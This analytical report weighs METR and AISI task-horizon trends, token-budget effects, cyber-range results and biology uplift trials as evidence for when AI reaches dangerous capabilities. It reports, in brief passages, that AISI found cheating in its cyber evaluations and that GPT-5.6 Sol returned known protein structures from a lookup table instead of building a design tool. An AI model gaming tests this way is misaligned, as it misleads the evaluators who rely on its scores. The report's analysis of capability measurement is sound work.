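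AISI calculated from METR's results since late 2024 that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure for cyber tasks. Including Mythos Preview lowered the doubling time to 4 months.

METR was running out of hard tasks as well. It estimated the 50% task time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had become really hard to tell different levels of ability apart in that range. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

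METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presents results for public models. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added far longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

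### From one hour to one month

Suppose models can now do one-hour tasks, and a project needs a month of expert work, or 167 working hours. The task time horizon has to grow 167-fold, which takes about 7.4 doublings, so the wait is about 7.4 times the doubling time.

| Series | Doubling time | Wait from one hour to one month |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 72 months |
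| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 59 months |
| METR, software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 52 months |
| Lyptus, cyber, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 42 months |
| AISI, cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 35 months |
| METR, software, models since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 months | 32 months |
| METR, software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 27 months |
| METR, software, models since 2024, new tasks | 2.9 months | 22 months |

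AISI's two estimates are only three months apart, but the first gives almost five years and the second gives just under three. Two people who agree on what a model can do today and what the project requires could therefore still disagree about whether it will take "two to three years" or "five years or more".

Much of the spread in doubling times comes from when each series starts. The two that go back to 2019 have doubling times of 7 months or more, while the three that count only models since 2024 have doubling times under 6 months. The choice of trend therefore depends largely on whether the faster growth since reasoning models appeared will last. If it comes from a one-time shift of computing into reinforcement learning, the longer series may predict future growth better.

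For software, events have partly settled the bet. METR's revised estimate of the 50% task time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is one hour. GPT-6 Astra came out 19 months later. If its time horizon is a 40-hour working week, the horizon doubled 5.3 times between the two models, or once every 3.6 months. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would have reached five hours, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months, 16 hours.

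Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes only two more doublings. Starting from September 2026, AI would reach month-long software tasks in spring 2027 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, in summer 2027 if every 4.7 months, and in early 2028 if every 8 months. Even the slow trend now puts that date within two years. Around the start of 2026, one of the method's main developers, writing for METR, still gave 2030 as the date on the long-run trend.

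This growth rate applies to the kind of task METR tests, at a 50% success rate, and it depends on the completion times METR uses for humans on the longest tasks. Critics have disputed the choice of tasks, the 50% threshold, and the human times.

### Artificial tasks and few timed experts

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger the world. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and he can quote METR's own paper in support. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. No task involves other agents that might cooperate or compete, and few require a model to economise on a scarce resource or penalise a mistake. He also objects that the people who supplied the timings were a tiny and biased sample drawn from the researchers' peers.

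Both complaints have merit, but they cast more doubt on the estimated level of the task time horizon than on its growth rate. If every human completion time were three times too long, the time horizon would also be three times too long at every date, but the doubling time would not change. The forecast dates would move later by 1.6 doublings, which is seven or eight months at AISI's faster rate. METR's author similarly argues that errors in individual timings barely affect the growth rate because the tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000.

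That defence is weaker for recent growth, which is what a short forecast relies on. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks rated at eight hours really take four. A model that progressed from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones would appear to have doubled its task length three times when it had doubled it only twice. A true doubling time of 7 months would then appear to be 4.7 months. The METR note acknowledges a version of this point, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the observation that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

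Other choices matter less. METR ignores failed human attempts, though if a person gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average by about 25%. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would shift a forecast date by about six weeks.

The tests' lack of realism is a more serious problem for cyber operations than these numbers show. An intruder on a live network faces defenders who respond, and one careless step can end the operation. AISI's tests had no active defenders, either in the narrow tasks or in the larger simulated networks. METR's task lengths do suit an attacker in one respect, because they reflect how long a newcomer needs. The people METR timed had never seen the code before, and someone breaking into an unfamiliar company is also new to its systems.

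### The 50% bar

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but thought the graph rested on a flawed premise. He objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts, and to crediting a model with a task length at which it succeeds only half the time. One of the tasks was to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, following a 3,000-word specification, and it took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

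Some evidence supports his first point. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. The METR author admits not knowing why. Human time predicts success on METR's own tasks well enough to fit a curve, but a new kind of task may not fit it.

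The second objection is easier to quantify. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% makes the task time horizon about five times shorter. Making up that difference takes 2.3 doublings, or 11 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months and 19 months at a doubling time of 8. The time horizons at the two success rates have grown at similar speeds, so the stricter requirement mainly delays when AI reaches a given task length. However, METR's 80% figure is not really independent of its 50% figure, because both come from the same fitted curve. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on very hard tasks can shift the estimate for easy ones.

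Nobody can measure time horizons at much higher success rates. On the same curve, the 99% time horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, but METR doesn't report such figures. A METR author estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks.

Whether a 50% success rate is too low a threshold depends on the consequences of failure. If a program can check whether an attack on a piece of software has worked, the attacker can keep trying. Five attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time if they were independent, but real attempts are not. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so even unlimited retries would solve only about two thirds of them. In biology,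 a failed attempt can use up weeks and materials that are hard to replace, and the person may not know which step went wrong, so an 80% or even a 99% threshold seems more appropriate.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

The most recent challenge uses records of AI at work inside the companies that build it. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam calculates that AI models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than those estimates would predict, so the gap was widening.

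The Google figure comes from the safety documents for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Naam notes that Google's chart covers only a single period, so it can't show a growth rate. The claims about growth therefore depend entirely on OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI has published two sets of results. For its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

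OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

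These numbers support Naam's point about the level more clearly than the one about growth. If we place tasks at the middle of their length range and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, the 50% task time horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, near AISI's figure. On the same curves, the 80% task time horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents improved so much on the longer tasks that the curve became flatter.

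So the same records can show fast or slow growth, depending on the success rate required. The 80% figures are less reliable here because they lie far outside the two ranges of task length used in the calculation. But if they are roughly right, they are evidence against METR's assumption that growth is similar at every success rate. Agents would occasionally be completing longer tasks than before, while still failing too often on short ones.

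Both results have limitations. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same when people learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, but it will understate improvement when people grow more ambitious and hand over harder work. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, but had to estimate how common these were.

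Part of the gap in level also comes from whose working time defines a task's length. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so the same piece of work counts as a shorter task when measured by their working time. If that explains a full factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold, which delays a forecast date by eight to ten months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. The whole gap would delay it by about two years, enough to turn a three-year forecast into a five-year one.

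### Why no task length marks a dangerous capability

Forecasting danger from any of these trends requires an estimate of how many hours a dangerous project takes. No developer or government has a well-founded one. If one expert thinks a project needs a week of skilled work and another thinks it needs a year, or about 2,000 hours, their estimates are 5.6 doublings apart. Those doublings would take 20 months at METR's November 2026 rate and 45 months at AISI's slower one, so this disagreement alone can shift the forecast by as much as the two-to-three-year window.

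Task length may also be the wrong property to measure. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. Searching thousands of programs for known types of flaw can be divided in the same way, so a model with a short task time horizon could do serious damage if someone ran enough copies. Long projects also usually involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and include no interaction with a human. METR's author therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year task time horizon would mean matching a worker who needs the usual guidance from a manager or one who needs none.

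Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026) makes a more general objection. It argues that a test can rank models, but that a small step in score might be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Human time was meant to provide a natural unit, and it does for task length, but going from 8 hours to 16 need not add as much danger as going from 4 to 8. The step that matters could be one that lets a criminal group do without its only specialist, and the chart does not show where that step is.

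AISI states that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how the measured skills would carry over to defended real-world systems. Still, the results mean that a government using last year's tests to plan for cyber risk will probably be planning for models that are several doublings out of date.

The trends offer much less evidence about biology because none of these series includes work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and organisms. METR has found exponential growth in other fields, but task time horizons differ widely between them. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw poorly. A hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings to close, or 31 months at a doubling time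 of 4.7 months. The gap may be larger for physical work. The METR author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's task time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

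## What tools and larger computing budgets add

A task time horizon describes a model and its set-up. AISI's figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, applies to that model with a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Better software around the same model, or more tokens, can make it more capable, and an attacker doesn't have to keep to a tester's budget. A forecast based on tests with simple scaffolds and small token budgets can therefore be out of date before anyone releases a new model.

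### How an agent uses more tokens

Without tools, a language model can only answer from its training and the text it is given. A scaffold lets it write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. It can also search files and keep notes. Notes matter in long runs because a model can process only limited text at once. In a common method called compaction, the model summarises its earlier work when it nears that limit, and the summary replaces the full record. This lets an agent continue for tens of millions of tokens.

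Testers can spend those tokens on one long attempt or several shorter ones. A long attempt lets the agent build on what it has found and correct its mistakes, while a fresh attempt helps when an early mistake has led to a dead end.

The gain from tools and larger computing budgets depends heavily on whether the agent can check its own work. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. Ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 89% of the time, and the model will find it if it can test its answers. Otherwise, it has little basis for choosing among the ten, and a random pick is still right only 20% of the time. Programming and hacking tasks usually allow such tests.

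*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models benefit from having their answers checked. Six models could submit as many answers as they liked to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Repeat attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced.

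Large computing budgets have only recently begun to improve results much in cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study with the security company Irregular, reports that earlier models tended to get stuck, so larger budgets did little to improve their results. The models of November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Their success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, and at the same rate the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

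Very long runs may do worse than this. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems worked with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but past a point that varied by system and task, continuing an attempt was no better than starting new ones. More tokens also can't fully make up for a weaker model. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of electronic circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with about 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with about 35 million.

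### AISI's study of token budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares the same models at different budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper gives the technical details, used 71 of the cyber tasks, so 8% is only about six. They also measured the average gain from exceeding the usual budget in other subjects:

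| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, health questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

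The gains on the two software tests look small because the usual budgets were already large. By AISI's figures, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget 600 times the usual size gained almost nothing. AISI notes that extra tokens help little where feedback is weak or absent, but that can't fully explain the result, because McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.5 points even when the models received a score after each answer. A chatbot advising someone in a laboratory may gain just as little, since it can't tell whether a step worked until the person reports back.

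In cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a long time horizon depends on completing those tasks. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

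A sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Someone who relied on the small-budget result in July 2026 would have expected a 14-hour task time horizon in August 2027, but it was already available in July 2026 to anyone who paid for the extra tokens. At AISI's older doubling time of 8 months, the same forecast would have been 22 months late. In the March study, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

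The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the collection took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from the fitted curve unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Any cheating that staff missed would inflate the scores.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the token budget also affects the measured growth rate. For models released in the year before the study, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A forecaster who uses small-budget tests would then underestimate both how capable models are now and how fast they are improving. According to McFadyen and colleagues, newer models improve mostly by solving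 harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less often by using fewer tokens. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

Nobody knows where the gains from tools and larger computing budgets stop. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, agents have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a single run that cost $2,600. In a cheaper run, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a bioinformatics program that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. No model could rebuild the largest programs. The models may also have partly memorized the programs in the test, since all of them are open source.

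### Attacks on simulated networks

Narrow cyber tasks test one skill at a time, while a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, tests whether an AI system can carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The AI system starts both attacks with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in from outside.

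No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. A chart described in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows that GPT-4o, from 2024, stopped making progress early in the attack. AISI gave GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens, but it had stopped improving by then, so more would probably not have helped much.

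In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in three of ten attempts, so a model can also gain a capability between releases.

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
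| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Best closed model | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

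Zero Energy is a harder range that AISI built with the US security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were told only to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

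GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, took 15 hours and cost $168. Even the July study's 50-million-token budget would have cut off more than half of the model's runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A government institute with unusually good access to the models therefore underestimated progress over a period of months.

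But a mistake in the set-up made the task easier. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models could reach more internal systems at the start than intended, though they had no login credentials. They also ran without their usual safeguards. Help Net Security adds that one standard Windows protection was switched off, and that the network was small and had no real users or the cloud services most organisations use. Some of these differences may have made the network harder to attack than a typical company's. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

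### Nobody was defending

None of the three ranges has people who watch for an intruder and respond. The Last Ones also has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigates what that protection finds.

Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting a team that then shut the intruder out, the agent would finish only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, because no published range result includes a measured detection rate.

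Defenders would also reduce the benefit of a large budget. Extra tokens help an agent because it can try again after failing, but on a live network those failures might alert defenders. A task time horizon measured with 50 million tokens and no penalty for failed attempts therefore probably overstates what an agent could do against a closely monitored company. It is a better guide to work the attacker can do in private, such as looking for flaws in a copy of the target's software.

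There is some evidence that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a few months earlier. Success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but the comparison does mean forecasters shouldn't assume evasion will improve at the same rate as other skills.

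Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network that two models broke into every time. The meaning of "hardened" affects forecast dates because OpenAI uses the word in a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach the highest threshold, "Critical", by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The December result looks very close to that description if Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. But if a hardened target must have a security team, nobody has yet published a test that could show whether a model meets the threshold in this way.

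### Agents and biological design software

In biology, the most important tools are AI models trained on protein or genetic data, which can predict how a molecule will behave or design a new one. Using them has usually required specialist skill, but a general-purpose agent could operate them for someone who lacks it. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that an agent combined with these tools may have abilities that testing either one alone would miss.

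In ABC-Bench, a test reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), every agent beat the median human expert on computer-based tasks that included designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. In three follow-up experiments, a robot controlled by scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences, so agents can already do some physical work in a suitably equipped laboratory. Chan and colleagues still conclude that AI helps mainly with the digital part of biology, and trials with human participants suggest the same.

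Some developers keep their design software private, partly to prevent misuse. That protection would be weak if an agent could rebuild the software from a published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October for AISI and the non-profit SecureBio. Coding agents had the original training data and 12 hours with one graphics chip, but no internet access. They saw either the full paper about a tool or only its abstract, and had three attempts in each condition. The researchers scored the rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original tool's result.

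For ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 110% when given the full paper and 101% when given only the abstract. The other three agents averaged between 77% and 92% with the full paper. A score above 100% doesn't mean the agent's tool is better overall, because the agents were optimising for the only measure that was scored. All four agents roughly matched a private tool for designing molecules. Attempts cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool.

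No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures and is the most complex of the three. Opus 5 reached about 60% in two of its six attempts and 7% or less in the other four. Almost all the structures from its two best attempts lacked a feature common in natural proteins, which may have made it easier to score well. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original, but it had built no design tool and instead returned known structures from a lookup table.

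The agents may have succeeded with ProteinMPNN partly from memory, because its code is public and they may have seen it in training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this. The private tool is a better test of whether agents can rebuild a tool without remembering it, because its code was never published. But its score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, and the agents scored so high that they had little room to improve. The study is therefore weaker evidence than its scores suggest that an agent could rebuild a secret tool. The agents also received the tools' training data. For a tool trained on restricted pathogen data, getting the data could be harder than rebuilding the tool.

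Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open source, so in many cases nobody needs to rebuild them. For those tools, an agent that can run them competently would matter more than one that can rebuild them.

Running the software is still only the start of a biological project. Stef van Grieken, chief executive of the protein-design company Cradle, said in *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom* (Buntz, 2026) that code "works or it doesn't", while a biological product has to pass through a long series of further steps. Agents also have trouble with scientific judgement in computational work. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, a field report by OpenAI and academic partners found that agents could modernise old research software but couldn't reliably tell whether its results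 were right.

### Which way the dates are wrong

Tests that give models small computing budgets detect capabilities too late. For AISI's cyber tasks, the delay was about a year in mid-2026, and it will grow if newer models continue to benefit more than older ones from extra tokens. Testers can remove most of the delay by using larger budgets, and AISI now reports results at several budget levels. In biology, larger budgets would probably reveal capabilities much earlier for design work on a computer but only slightly earlier for lab work, because extra tokens don't speed up physical steps such as growing cells.

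Tests without defenders may lead forecasters to expect the threat too early, and nobody has measured by how much. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the Zero Energy result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organisations have no such team. For them, a test range without defenders is fairly realistic, and an attacker's main remaining obstacles are the safeguards on commercial models and gaining initial access.

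These two errors affect different dates, so they don't cancel out. A larger budget brings forward the date when a model has an ability, while defenders delay the date when someone can use it successfully. That delay is longer at a bank than at a small firm with old software. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, and it plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network.

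## Biology: expert-level test scores, weaker results at the bench

No trend has been measured for laboratory work comparable to those in software and cyber operations. The evidence on biology comes from written tests and from trials that compare people with and without AI. AI models overtook most experts on the tests in early 2025, but the trials have found smaller gains than the test scores would suggest, with the weakest results in the wet lab.

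### The Virology Capabilities Test

A team led by Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published the best-known test in April 2025. Each question describes an experiment with viruses, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores, the questions cover knowledge that is necessary for competent lab work and hard to find by searching the web.

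The scoring is strict because a correct answer must pick out every true statement among the 4 to 10 that come with each question (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with 4 statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with 10. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues.

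OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. In April 2026 the top score on TakeOverBench's list was only 48%, for Claude Opus 4.5, and most of the experts whom o3 beat had presumably scored even lower.

When models scored below experts on biology tests, developers could reasonably think that a model could not replace an expert. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR, argues that developers have lost this reassurance because models now beat experts on most of these tests. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because an expert wrote each question in technical language and had already decided which facts mattered. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice what is odd about it, describe it to the model, and recognise a bad answer.

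### Early trials on paper

OpenAI published the first sizeable uplift trial in January 2024. It gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

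In RAND's study from the same month, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the web and others using the web and a language model, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates past uplift studies. The plans did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance in 64% of such studies. The models had their ordinary safeguards on, and the teams had trouble with refusals, so the study could have understated the models' capabilities. Anthropic's trial with 30 experts later in 2024 also found no significant uplift from Claude 3, even with a version trained only to be helpful.

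Peppin and colleagues (2024) drew much of their evidence from these results when they reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They considered whether language models might add to the danger by helping with information and planning, and whether biological design tools might do so by helping create something new. They judged the research on both to be young, often speculative and weak in its methods, and concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked at Cohere, which sells language models, though others were academics with no such interest.

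The conclusion about current systems soon stopped being a useful guide. Within four months o3 had its result on the virology test, and within six Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for biology. Writing for RAND in 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued against the sceptics that existing assessments underestimated the models because they put too much weight on skills that cannot be written down. The complaint about methods has held up better, since many later studies still have few participants and developers still withhold much of what they find.

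In the trial behind Anthropic's tighter safeguards, for example, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven large developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older one.

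With groups this small, two or three unusually able people can change a ratio substantially. A plan can also earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would make it fail. Two pilot studies in 2025 tested people in a laboratory, but they were just as small. Anthropic's had 8 participants and found no evidence of uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited 10 employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The five with AI did somewhat better than the five without, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

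### Fourfold gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a trial of purely computer-based work, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The trial used eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions and problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could switch between several leading models of mid-2025. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts without it.

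The published multiple of 4.16 starts from a low base. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so people with AI still failed most of the time. The ratio of those two numbers is 3.4, but the published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions. The comparison with experts may be uneven, because the experts had at most half an hour per question.

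The number of participants is also a little misleading. Just 10 people, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, answered all the multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The result for written questions therefore depends on how those 10 happened to work. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one programming task each.

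Even so, an effect of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, and two other findings make it more important. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. The models working alone also often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

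*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on physical work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant lab work, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

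The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the developers had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology. Everyone worked with harmless materials on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was how many people would complete all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

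| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

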